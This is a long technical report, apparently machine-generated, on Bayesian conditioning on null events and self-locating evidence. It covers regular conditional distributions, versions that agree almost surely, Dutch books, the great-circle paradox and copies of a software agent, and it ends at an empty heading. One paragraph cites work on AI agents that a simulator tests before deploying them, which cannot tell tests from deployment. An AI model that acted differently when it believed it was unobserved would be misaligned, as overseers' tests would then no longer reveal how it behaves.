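# Does the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox make an agent's updating on self-locating or probability-zero evidence ill-defined?

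## Probability-zero evidence and self-locating evidence

In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, two reasonable calculations of what looks like the same conditional probability give different answers. This happens only when the condition has probability zero, and probability textbooks mostly present the paradox as a warning against conditioning on such events. Philosophers have asked whether it also threatens the theory of rational belief, since an agent may well learn something to which it had given probability zero. A related worry concerns self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who or where one is, such as learning that one is the seventh of several identical copies.

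A Bayesian agent has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. Its credences before some piece of evidence arrives are its prior. When it learns E, it updates by conditionalization, which sets its new credence in any hypothesis H to the conditional probability of H given E under the prior. As Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities*, this rule requires the prior to include a conditional probability for every proposition given every piece of evidence the agent might receive.

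### Where the ratio formula stops

For most evidence, one line of arithmetic supplies these conditional probabilities. The ratio formula is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is positive.

The probability that a fair die shows six, given that it shows an even number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Suppose a machine draws a number X uniformly from the interval [0,1], so that the probability of X landing in any stretch of the interval equals the length of that stretch. The event that X equals exactly 0.3 lies inside the stretch from 0.299 to 0.301, so its probability is at most 0.002. The same argument works for arbitrarily short stretches around 0.3, so the probability must be zero. If an agent learns that X = 0.3, applying the ratio formula means dividing zero by zero.

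An event like X = 0.3 is a null event, meaning that it has probability zero but is still possible. Some null event happens on every draw, because the machine always produces an exact number. It is hard to accept that there is no fact about what to believe afterwards. If someone tosses a fair coin in another room, the probability of heads given that X = 0.3 is surely one half, but the ratio formula again yields zero over zero. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, takes failures like this to show that the ratio is an inadequate analysis of a concept people already had, rather than a definition beyond dispute.

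No choice of prior can eliminate null events on an uncountable set (one whose members cannot all be put in an infinite list). Hájek proves that any probability measure on such a set fails to give positive probability to uncountably many of its subsets. Among uncountably many mutually exclusive events, at most one can have probability above 1/2, at most two can have probability above 1/3, and so on, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every event with positive probability is above one of these thresholds, so only countably many of the events can have positive probability, which leaves uncountably many without it.

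Some philosophers keep the principle that a rational agent gives positive probability to everything possible. They can appeal to infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, but Kolmogorov's axioms allow only real numbers as probabilities. Rescorla adds in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that an agent that updates on E by the ratio formula ends up with credence zero in not-E, even though not-E is as possible as before. The principle therefore conflicts with ordinary conditionalization even when no continuous quantity is involved.

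### What an observation can settle

Each exact value of X can have probability zero even though the values together have probability one. This is consistent with countable additivity, the axiom that when events A1, A2, A3 and so on exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. For example, the first head in a run of coin tosses comes on toss one with probability 1/2, on toss two with probability 1/4, and so on, and these probabilities sum to 1. The axiom applies only to events that can be put in a list, and the points of [0,1] cannot, so it does not require their probabilities to sum to 1. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) reports that Borel brought countable additivity into probability in 1909 and that Kolmogorov included it in the axioms of his 1933 book. Countable additivity remains controversial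 among philosophers, and it matters again when there are infinitely many copies of an agent.

Kolmogorov's treatment of null evidence starts with all the results an observation could have. These results divide the possibilities into a partition, a set of cells of which exactly one obtains. The possible readings of a thermometer form a partition, as do the events X = x for each number x in [0,1]. Easwaran argues that in updating, measuring evidential support, and decision theory, the things on which one conditions always come as the cells of a partition.

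The matching sigma-algebra is the collection of events whose truth or falsity the observation can settle. If someone reports only whether a die came up even or odd, the sigma-algebra contains four events: "even", "odd", and the trivial events "some number came up" and "no number came up". It does not contain "six", which the report does not settle. In general, a sigma-algebra contains the negation of each of its events and the union of any list of them, because anyone who can settle the original events can also settle these. An agent that learns the exact value of X can tell, for any a and b, whether X lies between them, so the sigma-algebra contains these events and all those built from them by negation and union. Rescorla describes the sigma-algebra as an "information filter" that limits what the agent learns about the true outcome.

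### Regular conditional distributions

Kolmogorov replaced the ratio formula with a rule that covers all possible observations at once. A regular conditional distribution assigns each possible observation a probability distribution over all events, subject to two conditions.

Measurability requires that the new probability of an event depend only on what the observation settles. If two outcomes give the same reading, the agent must have the same new credences in both. Formally, for every event A and number a, the event "the new probability of A is at most a" must belong to the sigma-algebra.

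*Averaging back to the prior.* Take any event G that the observation settles. Average the new probability of A over the outcomes in G, weighting them by the prior. The result must equal the prior probability of A and G together:

∫ P(A given the observation) dP, taken over G, = P(A and G).

In the die example, these conditions give the same answer as the ratio formula. Let c be the probability of a six after the report "even". Measurability makes c the same for every even outcome. Averaging over "even" then requires c × 1/2 = 1/6, so c = 1/3. If "even" had probability zero, the requirement would be c × 0 = 0, which any c satisfies. This is why more than one regular conditional distribution can fit the same prior and partition.

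A continuous case illustrates the conditions. A point is chosen uniformly from the unit square, with horizontal coordinate X and vertical coordinate Y, and the agent observes X. The cells of its partition are the vertical lines, each of which has probability zero. The natural rule spreads the agent's credence evenly along the observed line. Let A be the event that the point lies below the diagonal, where Y is less than X. On the line X = 0.3, the segment below the diagonal has length 0.3, so the rule gives A probability 0.3. In general, it gives A probability x on the line X = x.

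This rule depends only on X, so it is measurable. To check the averaging, first let G be the whole square. The average of x from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and the region below the diagonal fills half the square. Now let G be the left half, where X is at most 0.5. Integrating x from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.125. The part of the left half below the diagonal is a triangle with two perpendicular sides of length 0.5, so its area is also 0.125.

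A lazy agent, by contrast, keeps credence 1/2 in A whatever it sees. Its rule averages to 1/2 over the whole square, which is correct, but over the left half it gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, twice the correct figure. The averaging condition excludes this rule because the condition must hold for every G that the observation settles, not only the whole square.

Working statisticians seldom check such integrals. They divide the joint density of the unknown and the data by the density of the data, much as in the ratio formula but with densities in place of probabilities. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, work through an example with a waiting time, such as the wait for a bus. The unknown is the rate θ at which buses come, with prior density 4θe^(−2θ) and mean 1. Given θ, the wait has density θe^(−θy). After a wait of exactly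 y, the density of θ is proportional to θ²e^(−(2+y)θ), with mean 3/(2 + y). A wait of 1 leaves the expected rate at 1, and a wait of 4 lowers it to 0.5. Each exact wait has probability zero, yet the posterior means, weighted by the density of the waits, average to the prior mean of 1. The calculation gives a posterior for every y, and the agent uses the one for the wait it observed.

Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as disintegration*, explain why it takes a theorem to show that such a family exists in general. For any single event A, one can always find a suitable conditional probability, but its values are arbitrary on some set of observations of probability zero. Because there are very many events, and even more sequences of events whose probabilities have to add up, these exceptional sets could together cover every observation, leaving none for which the conditional probabilities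 form a probability distribution. On a standard Borel space, one can choose the conditional probabilities so that they form a distribution for every observation. Standard Borel spaces include the real line, the plane, the surface of a sphere and the set of infinite sequences of coin tosses, and they cover practically every model in use. The known counterexamples depend on sets so irregular that the underlying measure cannot assign them a probability. Rescorla thinks these should not trouble anyone who accepts countable additivity, since they must already accept that some sets have no probability.

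In what Rescorla calls Kolmogorov conditionalization, an agent picks a regular conditional distribution in advance and adopts the probabilities it prescribes for whatever observation comes in. He concedes that this is an idealization. No eye or instrument measures a quantity to infinitely many decimal places, and no finite mind could store the result. He defends the idealization on the grounds that statistics, robotics and cognitive science all use models with exact continuous observations as benchmarks for more realistic models.

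### "You are copy 7"

Self-locating evidence is about one's own place in the world, whereas the earlier evidence, such as where a point fell or how long a bus took, was about the world itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to attend to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

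David Lewis gave an extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which one he is. No further description of the world could help them. Lewis therefore let beliefs distinguish between possibilities within a single world. These possibilities are centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a marked individual and a time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. The gods know which possible world they are in, but each still has two centred worlds open to him.

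Suppose that a laboratory runs ten copies of a software agent, numbered 1 to 10, in separate rooms that look alike, and that only copy 7's door is unlocked. Every copy knows this, and also knows that each room's screen will soon display the number of the copy inside. One copy then reads "You are copy 7." The message rules out nine of its ten centred worlds and gives it a reason to try the door, even though it has learnt nothing new about the world, since it already knew that copy 7 would see those words.

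Recent work on AI agents uses settings of this kind. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies problems in which a simulator tests an agent, possibly several times in a row, and deploys it only if it behaves as intended every time. An agent with no memory of earlier runs has to act without knowing whether the present run is a test. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that simulates a person so well that the person cannot tell whether he or she is the simulation. It also raises the question of whether running an AI and its duplicate on two computers, in identical artificial surroundings, results in two conscious beings or one. The answer bears on how many centred worlds there are to count.

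Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, but an agent that is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon ought to give up that certainty half an hour later. This problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia article, is an exception to what Lewis expected in 1979, when he wrote that once centred worlds replace worlds in decision theory, "all else is just as before". Most philosophers who work on the question now agree that beliefs about the time require some amendment to the rule. The difficulty arises because the truth value of such beliefs changes as time passes, not because of probability zero. "I am copy 7" stays true of copy 7, so one can study the effect of learning it without first choosing among the amendments.

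### The argument in four steps

Null evidence and self-locating evidence meet in an argument that an agent's update can be ill-defined. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A regular conditional distribution is unique only up to a set of observations of probability zero.
2. Some of the evidence that an agent can receive, self-locating evidence included, is null.
3. The prior and the event learnt must between them fix a well-defined update.
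4. So, for some evidence, the agent's update is ill-defined.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, two equally lawful rules give different results on some evidence. Under premise 3, the agent may not bring in anything else to choose between them. Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, reports the resulting suspicion that conditional probabilities given null events are "indeterminate or ill-posed", but he aims to defend Kolmogorov's theory against it.

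Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on premise 3, which has a respectable source. In *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) list transparency, meaning that the posterior follows from the prior and the event alone, among the reasons ordinary conditioning became standard practice. They want conditioning on null events to meet the same requirements, although their own method also needs a measure of distance between possibilities. Kolmogorov rejected this demand from the start, calling conditional probability given an isolated hypothesis of probability zero "inadmissible" (quoted by Chang and Pollard).

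The next section covers premise 1 and how much freedom "up to a set of probability zero" leaves. The paradox, in which a random point on a sphere turns out to lie on a particular great circle, tests premise 3, because the prior and the event stay the same while the partition changes. The section on sensors, limits and metrics also covers premise 3, including what else might supply the missing information. The sections on copies cover premise 2, starting with finitely many copies and moving on to copies with continuous experiences and to infinite populations. The section on the Eternal Coin, a coin that somebody has tossed every day for ever, also does.

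The sections on copies also examine the argument's assumption that the agent has a prior over centred worlds. The ten copies in their ten rooms had to divide their credence somehow before the screens lit up, and the description of the laboratory doesn't specify how. The report then considers whether an ill-defined update, where there is one, would ever change what an agent does.

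## How far a prior fixes the update: versions that agree almost surely

The argument's first premise is that a regular conditional distribution is unique only up to a set of observations of probability zero. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, share a prior and will observe the same quantity, so they also share a partition. Each independently chooses a regular conditional distribution. These two versions agree almost surely, meaning that with probability one Ann and Bob will reach the same posterior.

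### Why two versions almost surely agree

Start with a single event A. Let G be the set of observations after which Ann gives A a higher probability than Bob does. Both rules depend only on what the observation settles, so the observation also settles G, and the averaging condition applies to it:

∫ (Ann's probability of A) dP over G = P(A and G) = ∫ (Bob's probability of A) dP over G.

But Ann's probability is higher than Bob's everywhere on G. If G had positive probability, her integral would be larger than his. So G has probability zero, and by the same reasoning so does the set of observations after which Bob's probability is higher.

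Each event has its own null set on which Ann and Bob may disagree about its probability. There are uncountably many events, and an uncountable union of null sets need not be null. On the real line, however, it is enough to check the events "at most q" for rational q, because two probability distributions that agree on all of these agree on every event. There are only countably many rationals, so by countable additivity the union of their null sets has probability zero. Outside that union, Ann and Bob have the same posterior. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001), in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, prove this for any space whose events are generated by a countable family, which includes every standard Borel space. Berti, Dreassi and Rigo note that countable generators, together with a mild regularity condition on the prior called perfectness, also guarantee that a regular conditional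 distribution exists.

An example from Seidenfeld and colleagues shows why the family has to be countable. Let the only events be the countable subsets of [0,1] and their complements, and give each point probability zero. The agents learn which of these events are true. Ann moves all her credence to the observed point, while Bob keeps his prior. Both rules satisfy the definition, and the probabilities they give any single event differ only on a null set of observations. Yet after every observation x, Ann gives the event "the point is x" probability one and Bob gives it zero.

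### Changing one posterior

Even with countable generators, two versions can disagree completely at any given observation. Suppose the point is drawn uniformly from the unit square and the agent observes its horizontal coordinate X. After the observation X = 0.3, the natural rule gives probability 0.3 to A, the event that the point lies below the diagonal. Suppose Bob follows this rule everywhere except at X = 0.3, where he becomes certain that the vertical coordinate Y is 0.9 and so gives A probability zero.

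Bob's posterior is still a probability distribution after every observation, and it still depends only on X. All the averages are unchanged because the line X = 0.3 has probability zero. His rule is therefore a regular conditional distribution. He could make a similar change at every rational value of X, since the rationals together have probability zero. In the bus example, a version could likewise put the expected rate at about 0.5 after a wait of 3.99 or 4.01, and at 100 after a wait of exactly 4.

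This suggests an objection to relying on almost-sure uniqueness. X must take some exact value, and every exact value has probability zero, so the theorem does not determine the posterior for any particular observation the agent could make. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, describe this as a long-standing difficulty for statistics, where people want the posterior for the particular value they observed.

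The theorem shows that any two versions, fixed in advance, will almost surely agree on the observation. This is compatible with the objection that for any observation, there are two versions that disagree on it, because the choice of versions can depend on the observation. There are uncountably many versions, and their null sets of disagreement together cover the whole interval.

So the prior constrains a plan for all observations much more tightly than it constrains any one posterior. The lazy agent, which kept credence 1/2 in A whatever it saw, broke the averaging condition. But if an agent with no plan observes X = 0.3 and then adopts some posterior, the prior doesn't rule it out, since some version contains that posterior. An agent that follows Kolmogorov conditionalization always has an update because it chose its rule in advance, though the objection does show that the prior didn't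 determine which rule it chose.

### Continuous versions

Bob's rule looks absurd because it gives A a probability of about 0.3 at X = 0.2999 and at X = 0.3001, but zero in between. The main reply to the objection is to require that the posterior vary continuously with the observation, so that close readings lead to close posteriors. At most one version is continuous on the support of the observations, the set of values x such that every open interval around x has positive probability.

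To prove this, suppose two versions are both continuous at a point x in the support, and one gives A probability 0.3 there while the other gives it 0.5. By continuity, the gap stays above 0.1 throughout some interval around x. That interval has positive probability because x is in the support. But two versions can disagree about A only on a null set, so there can be no such gap. Ackerman and colleagues prove the same for whole posteriors, using a distance between probability distributions in place of the gap between two numbers. They trace the idea back at least to Tjur's 1974 work.

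Most textbook models have a continuous version. Bayes' rule with densities produces one whenever the observation has, for each value of the unknown, a density that is positive, bounded, and continuous in the observation and the unknown together. The bus model meets these conditions if we consider only waits longer than some fixed positive time, however short, and its posterior mean, 3/(2 + y), varies smoothly with the wait y. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that this is why people who work only with such models can ignore the existence of other versions.

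To apply the continuity requirement, the agent must know which observations are close to one another, and a probability measure doesn't contain this information. Suppose a machine draws X uniformly from [0,1] and then makes a coin that lands heads with probability X. The continuous version gives heads probability x after the observation X = x. Now suppose the agent reads X from a display that is accurate except that it swaps two numbers, showing 0.8 when X is 0.3 and 0.3 when X is 0.8. The agent knows about the fault, so the display determines the same events as X does, and the displayed number is also uniformly distributed. But a version that is continuous in the displayed number gives heads probability 0.8 when X is 0.3. The agent should reject that version because of what it knows about how the machine makes coins.

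A unique continuous version can also be very sensitive to the prior. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the posterior can depend discontinuously on the prior, even among priors that have continuous versions. Take the uniform prior on the square and move one percent of the probability into a thin box around X = 0.3, 0.0001 wide, with Y between 0.9 and 1. Smoothing the edges of the box keeps the version continuous. No event's probability changes by more than 0.01, but at X = 0.3 the box contributes a density of 0.01/0.0001 = 100, compared with 0.99 from the rest of the square. The posterior therefore puts about 99% of its weight on values of Y above 0.9, and the probability of A drops from 0.3 to about 0.003. An agent that knows its own prior only to within one percent can't use continuity to determine what to believe at X = 0.3.

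### When no continuous version exists

Ackerman and colleagues also describe a model in which every version is discontinuous everywhere. A machine chooses X after a fair coin flip. On heads, it picks a rational number between 0 and 1 from a fixed list, taking the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. On tails, it draws X uniformly from [0,1].

Each rational on the list has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies to it, and the agent should be certain of heads after seeing one. After seeing almost any irrational, it should be certain of tails. Every interval contains both, so the probability of heads jumps between one and zero everywhere. Discarding a null set of observations doesn't remove the jumps, because the rationals all have positive probability and can't be discarded.

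Continuity therefore cannot settle what to believe after observing that X = 1/√2, which is irrational. Logic can settle it here, because the machine never produces an irrational number on heads, so an agent certain that X = 1/√2 must be certain of tails. This argument assumes that the posterior makes the agent certain of what it observed, which the definition of a regular conditional distribution does not guarantee.

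Measurement noise restores continuity here. Let the agent observe Z, which is X plus an independent, normally distributed error. Every exact value of Z is still null. But Z has a positive, bounded and continuous density h if the coin landed heads, and another such density t if it landed tails. Since the coin is fair,

P(heads given Z = z) = h(z) / (h(z) + t(z)),

which varies continuously with z.

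Ackerman and colleagues care about continuity because a program can compute only continuous functions of an exact observation. It reads the digits of X one by one and must reach any given accuracy after finitely many of them. In the example with rationals, no program can compute the posterior on any set of observations with probability one.

For their main theorem, they construct two quantities that a program can generate from coin tosses, such that the conditional distribution of one given the other encodes the halting problem. This is the problem of telling which programs eventually stop, and no program can solve it. In a refined construction, the conditional distribution has a version that is continuous everywhere, so the update is unique in the sense just described, but no program can compute it. Adding independent noise with a bounded, computable density to the observation makes the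 posterior computable.

### Product structure

Many models consist of independent parts, which gives another way to choose a version. In the unit square, the prior is the product of uniform distributions for X and Y. Fixing X at x and leaving the distribution of Y unchanged gives a posterior for every x without exception, and the resulting rule is the natural one.

The product recipe does not depend on closeness between observations, so it also works in finite cases where continuity cannot single out a posterior. Suppose a fair coin lies in one room and a lamp stands in another, and the agent gives probability zero to the lamp being lit. The observation "lit" has no neighbours with positive probability, so it lies outside the support, and every posterior there is trivially continuous. The recipe leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

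The prior assigns probability 1/2 to heads with the lamp off, 1/2 to tails with the lamp off, and zero to each combination with the lamp on. Suppose another agent thinks the lamp is wired to the coin and could light up only on heads. It is equally sure that the lamp is off, so it has the same four probabilities, but if it sees the lamp lit, it should become certain of heads. Both priors are products in the mathematical sense. The recipe works for the first agent because that agent takes the coin and the lamp to be independent even in a case to which it gave probability zero, and its prior does not contain that judgement.

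Premise 3 required the prior and the event learnt to fix the update by themselves. Continuity adds a notion of closeness, and product structure adds a view about which parts of the world are independent. Agents that do science usually have both. Without them, the prior would not determine their posterior at X = 0.3.

### Whether coherence selects a version

Coherence might seem a less demanding source of extra constraints, because it requires only that an agent's credences and plans fit together. Philosophers often test for coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that the agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. Some of the bets may come before the observation and some after it.

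Rescorla proves that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its plan for updating violates the averaging condition. In his construction, applied here to the lazy agent, the bookie offers before the observation to buy a ticket from the agent if X turns out to be below 0.5. The ticket pays 1 if A is true, and its price is the value x that the agent observes. The agent finds this fair because it expects to receive 0.125 (the integral of x from 0 to 0.5) and to pay out 0.125 (the prior probability that A is true and X is below 0.5).

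If X turns out to be below 0.5, the bookie sells the agent a ticket on A for 0.5. The lazy agent finds this fair too, since its credence in A is still 1/2. The two tickets cancel. The agent has received x and paid 0.5, so at X = 0.2 it has lost 0.3.

To make the loss certain, the bookie adds a side bet at the start. It refunds half of the agent's loss if X is below 0.5 and costs the agent 0.125 otherwise. The expected refund and the expected payment are both 0.0625, so the agent accepts the bet. At every value x below 0.5, the agent now loses (0.5 − x)/2, which is 0.15 at x = 0.2 and shrinks towards zero as x approaches 0.5. At every value from 0.5 upwards, the agent loses 0.125.

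Rescorla also proves the converse, that an agent that updates by a regular conditional distribution is not open to a Dutch book. Suppose the bookie has a strategy for choosing bets after the observation, and the agent would find each bet acceptable when it was offered. By the averaging condition, the expected value of the strategy before the observation is the average of the expected values after it. None of these is negative, so the agent would have accepted the whole strategy at the start. The combined bets, earlier and later, therefore have an expected value of at least zero, so they can bring a loss with positive probability only if they also bring a gain with positive probability. The theorems assume that the agent learns exactly one cell of a partition, so overlapping evidence needs separate treatment.

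The converse holds for every version, including Bob's, so avoiding Dutch books doesn't narrow the choice. Bob can still lose money at the single value X = 0.3. Suppose a bookie sells him a ticket on A for 0.3, on condition that X = 0.3, and buys it back for nothing if that condition is met. Bob loses 0.3 if X = 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Rescorla calls this a semi-Dutch book, in which a loss is possible and a gain is not, but the loss may have probability zero. He doesn't think it reveals any defect, because the agent is certain that the loss won't occur. Anyone who gives a possible event probability zero can lose in the same way, since they would pay 1 for a ticket that returns 1 unless the event happens.

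Even if we take semi-Dutch books seriously, they don't favour the natural rule. Ann follows that rule. Before the observation, she will pay any price up to 1 for a ticket on A conditional on X = 0.3, because the condition has probability zero and so the bet has zero expected value for her at any such price. A bookie can sell her the ticket for 1 and, if she observes X = 0.3, buy it back for 0.3. She then loses 0.7, which is more than Bob lost.

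Rescorla concludes that Dutch books cannot fix conditional probabilities any further than Kolmogorov's theory does. He doubts that other practical considerations could, since differences confined to events of probability zero do not affect expected values, but he leaves open whether purely epistemic considerations might. He also separates the theorems from the disputed inference that an agent who can lose money is irrational, and he does not rely on that inference.

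### Posteriors that give the evidence probability zero

With the ratio formula, the probability of E given E is always one. The corresponding property of a regular conditional distribution is propriety. A rule is proper at an observation if the posterior there gives probability one to everything the observation establishes. The definition of a regular conditional distribution doesn't guarantee propriety at a null observation. After observing X = 0.3, Bob could become certain that the point lies on the line X = 0.8, and his rule would still be a version of the conditional distribution.

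If countably many events generate all the events that the observation can settle, as they do whenever the agent observes a real-valued quantity, the updating rule can be improper only on a null set. For any event G that the observation can settle, the averaging condition requires that the new probability of G, integrated over G, equal P(G). Since no probability exceeds one, the new probability of G must be one almost everywhere on G. The same is true of each generator and its complement, and the countably many null sets where it fails have a null union, so the rule is proper at almost every observation.

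Without countable generators, a regular conditional distribution can give probability zero to what the agent has learned, and can do so almost everywhere. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss a standard example in which X is uniform on [0,1]. The agent has credences about all the usual events but learns only whether X lies in each countable set. This tells it the exact value of X, since each single point is a countable set. But every event it can settle has prior probability zero or one. The rule "keep the prior whatever happens" is therefore a regular conditional distribution, because it is constant, and so measurable, and integrating it over any event of probability zero or one gives the correct joint probability. An agent that follows this rule still gives X = 0.3 probability zero after learning that X = 0.3.

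Moving all credence to the observed point does not remedy this, because that rule is not measurable. It makes the new probability of "X is below 0.5" one for some observations and zero for others, so it is measurable only if the sigma-algebra contains that event. The sigma-algebra does not contain it, because neither the event nor its complement is countable. Ann could use this remedy in the earlier example because "X is below 0.5" was not among the events to which she gave a probability. Here, every version is improper at almost every observation.

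Infinite coin tossing gives the same result in a less contrived way. Suppose that an agent learns everything about an infinite sequence of fair tosses that does not depend on any finite number of them, such as whether heads comes up infinitely often. By a theorem of Kolmogorov's, each such event has probability zero or one, so keeping the prior is again a lawful rule. But the agent has also learnt which class the sequence belongs to, where sequences share a class if they differ in only finitely many tosses. Each class is countable and has probability zero, so an agent that keeps its prior gives probability zero to the class that it knows contains the sequence. Such a posterior is improper, and Seidenfeld and colleagues hold that an improper posterior cannot represent coherent degrees of belief.

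Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, replies that nobody resembling a human being could receive such evidence. Following Easwaran, he points out that an agent would have to grasp uncountably many propositions at once, and he knows of no scientific model of belief that uses observations of this kind. This seems right for both examples. It also means that Kolmogorov conditionalization gives no usable update on some forms of evidence, however fanciful.

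With countable generators, the remaining exceptions can usually be removed. In the ordinary statistical set-up, each possibility pairs a state of the world with an observation. At an exceptional observation, the agent can put all its credence on one fixed state paired with what it has observed. This makes the rule proper everywhere without changing any average. Rescorla reports a theorem by Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski that rules out any such repair for certain quantities with a very irregular set of possible values, but he thinks these rarely if ever arise in practice.

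In *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, Meehan and Zhang (2020) hold that it is irrational to plan to give one's evidence probability zero, and they think a bookie could easily exploit such a plan. In the example with countable sets, the bookie can wait for the observation x and then ask the agent for a ticket that pays 1 if X = x. The agent assigns that event probability zero, so it gives the ticket away and loses 1, whatever x is. Meehan and Zhang propose a revised norm, Kolmogorov–Blackwell conditionalization, and prove a Dutch book theorem and a converse for it. As Rescorla states the result, an agent avoids their Dutch books exactly when it updates by a regular conditional distribution that is proper at almost every observation.

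This is consistent with Rescorla's own converse theorem because the two sides define a bookie's strategy differently. Rescorla requires that anyone who knows what information the bookie received and which events occurred can work out what the bet paid. The strategy just described fails the formal version of this requirement, because working out the payoff means comparing the reported value with the true one, and no countable collection of events that the agent can settle distinguishes every point from every other. Meehan and Zhang assume that the information is true, so they need only the actual payoff to be a random variable, and a constant loss of 1 is one.

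Rescorla objects that a bookie who cannot detect a win will never collect, so the agent's loss is not sure. His objection depends on the possibility that the bookie doesn't know its information is true, or that the agent doesn't know that the bookie knows. If the bookie does know, and the agent knows that, the agent has given away a winning ticket. Rescorla also doubts the principle behind the revised norm, that one should be certain of one's total evidence, because he thinks people can know things without giving them credence one.

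However this dispute turns out, the revised norm doesn't help to choose between Ann and Bob in the unit square, because every version there is proper at almost every observation and so satisfies the norm. Requiring propriety at every observation would stop Bob from moving to the line X = 0.8, but he could still become certain that Y = 0.9.

### Evidence that may be false

The Dutch book results so far assume that whatever the agent learns is true. Real agents misread instruments and trust bad reports, and Rescorla extends his theorems to cover such mistakes. In this extension, the agent becomes certain of an answer to every question the observation was supposed to settle, but the answers may be wrong. The bookie becomes certain of the same answers, so it has no advantage. A Dutch book must now produce a loss whatever the truth is and whatever the agent has become certain of.

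Rescorla proves that such a book can be made against any proper rule that violates the averaging condition, but not against any regular conditional distribution. He restricts the first theorem to proper rules because an agent who is certain that X = 0.3 cannot adopt a posterior that gives X = 0.3 a probability below one, as an improper rule could require.

Mistakes also make null sets of exceptions harder to dismiss. If evidence is always true, an agent can be sure that it will never observe an exceptional value. Rescorla points out that if evidence can be false, the agent may be certain that X won't take an exceptional value and still think it will quite likely come to believe that X has one. He raises this as a worry about impropriety, but it applies equally to the choice of version. Suppose that the sensor for X has a 10% chance of being stuck at 0.3. X equals 0.3 with probability zero,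 but Ann and Bob will read "0.3" with probability 0.1. If they accept that reading as true, they will end up with different credences in A.

In this example the agents can avoid the problem by conditioning on the reading instead of on X. The reading "0.3" has probability 0.1, so the ratio formula applies. A working sensor shows exactly 0.3 with probability zero, so the agents should conclude that the sensor is stuck. If the fault is independent of where the point fell, they have learnt nothing about the point, and both should return to their prior credence of 1/2 in A.

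## The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox: one event, two partitions

Two agents with the same prior and the same partition can disagree after a null observation only if they choose different versions of the conditional probability, and requiring continuity often leaves only one version. In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, two agents share a prior and learn the same null event but use different partitions. They reach different posteriors even though each uses the only continuous version for their own partition.

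### A point on a great circle

Suppose a machine picks a point uniformly from the surface of a globe, so that regions of equal area have equal probability. An agent learns that the point lies on the Greenwich circle, which runs through both poles along the 0° and 180° meridians. Like the equator, it is a great circle, one that cuts the globe into equal halves. How likely is the point to be within 30° of the equator?

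Someone who thinks about length will say 1/3. The Greenwich circle crosses the equator twice, and at each crossing a 60° arc lies within 30° of the equator. The two arcs make up 120° of the circle's 360°.

Someone who thinks about area will say 1/2. The region between latitudes φ south and φ north covers a fraction sin φ of the globe, and sin 30° is 1/2, so half the globe lies within 30° of the equator. Latitude and longitude are independent, so learning the longitude should not change this probability.

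The two answers come from two ways of replacing the circle with a thin strip around it. A strip has positive probability, so we can apply the ratio formula and then let the strip shrink. The first strip contains every point within 1° of longitude of the circle. It consists of two wedges that are about 222 km wide at the equator, 111 km wide at latitude 60°, and come to a point at the poles. Exactly half of their area lies within 30° of the equator, however thin they are. The second strip contains every point within 111 km of the circle. It has the same width all the way round, and the share of its area within 30° of the equator tends to 1/3 as it gets thinner.

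The wedges correspond to the partition of the globe into meridian circles, the great circles through both poles. These circles all meet at the poles, so the poles need their own cell, which has probability zero. The bands correspond to the partition into circles parallel to the Greenwich circle, just as circles of latitude are parallel to the equator. The Greenwich circle belongs to both partitions.

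Each partition has a lawful updating rule. An agent that observes the meridian circle gives probability 1/2 to the region within 30° of the equator, whichever circle it observes, and this averages to the prior of 1/2. An agent that observes the parallel circle spreads its credence evenly around it. This gives the region probability 1/3 on the Greenwich circle and 1/2 on a circle 45° away. A circle more than 60° away is a small ring around a point on the equator and lies inside the region, so the probability there is 1. Weighted by the prior, the probabilities across all the parallel circles also average to 1/2.

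Both rules vary continuously from one circle to the next. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, shows that only one rule for each partition satisfies both continuity and the averaging condition. In the unit square, continuity ruled out Bob's odd posterior at X = 0.3. Here both rules are already continuous, so requiring continuity does not remove the disagreement between 1/3 and 1/2.

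The problem goes back to Joseph Bertrand's 1889 textbook. As Shafer and Vovk recount, Bertrand asked how likely it is that two random points on a sphere are less than a sixth of a degree apart. He first compared areas, and his formula gives about 2 in a million. He then supposed he knew the great circle through the two points and treated equal arcs of it as equally likely, which gives about 9 in ten thousand. He concluded that the question was ill-posed. Borel replied in 1909 that the second calculation was wrong. The great circles through the first point form a bundle that is widest 90° away, so the second point is more likely to be there than close to the first.

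Borel was right about Bertrand's question, which concerns an event of positive probability and so has one answer. Any correct calculation that averages over the great circles through the first point must agree with the comparison of areas. But Borel's reply doesn't tell an agent what to believe if it learns only that a point lies on a particular great circle, because that circle also belongs to partitions in which the neighbouring circles never meet.

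### Two equal speeds

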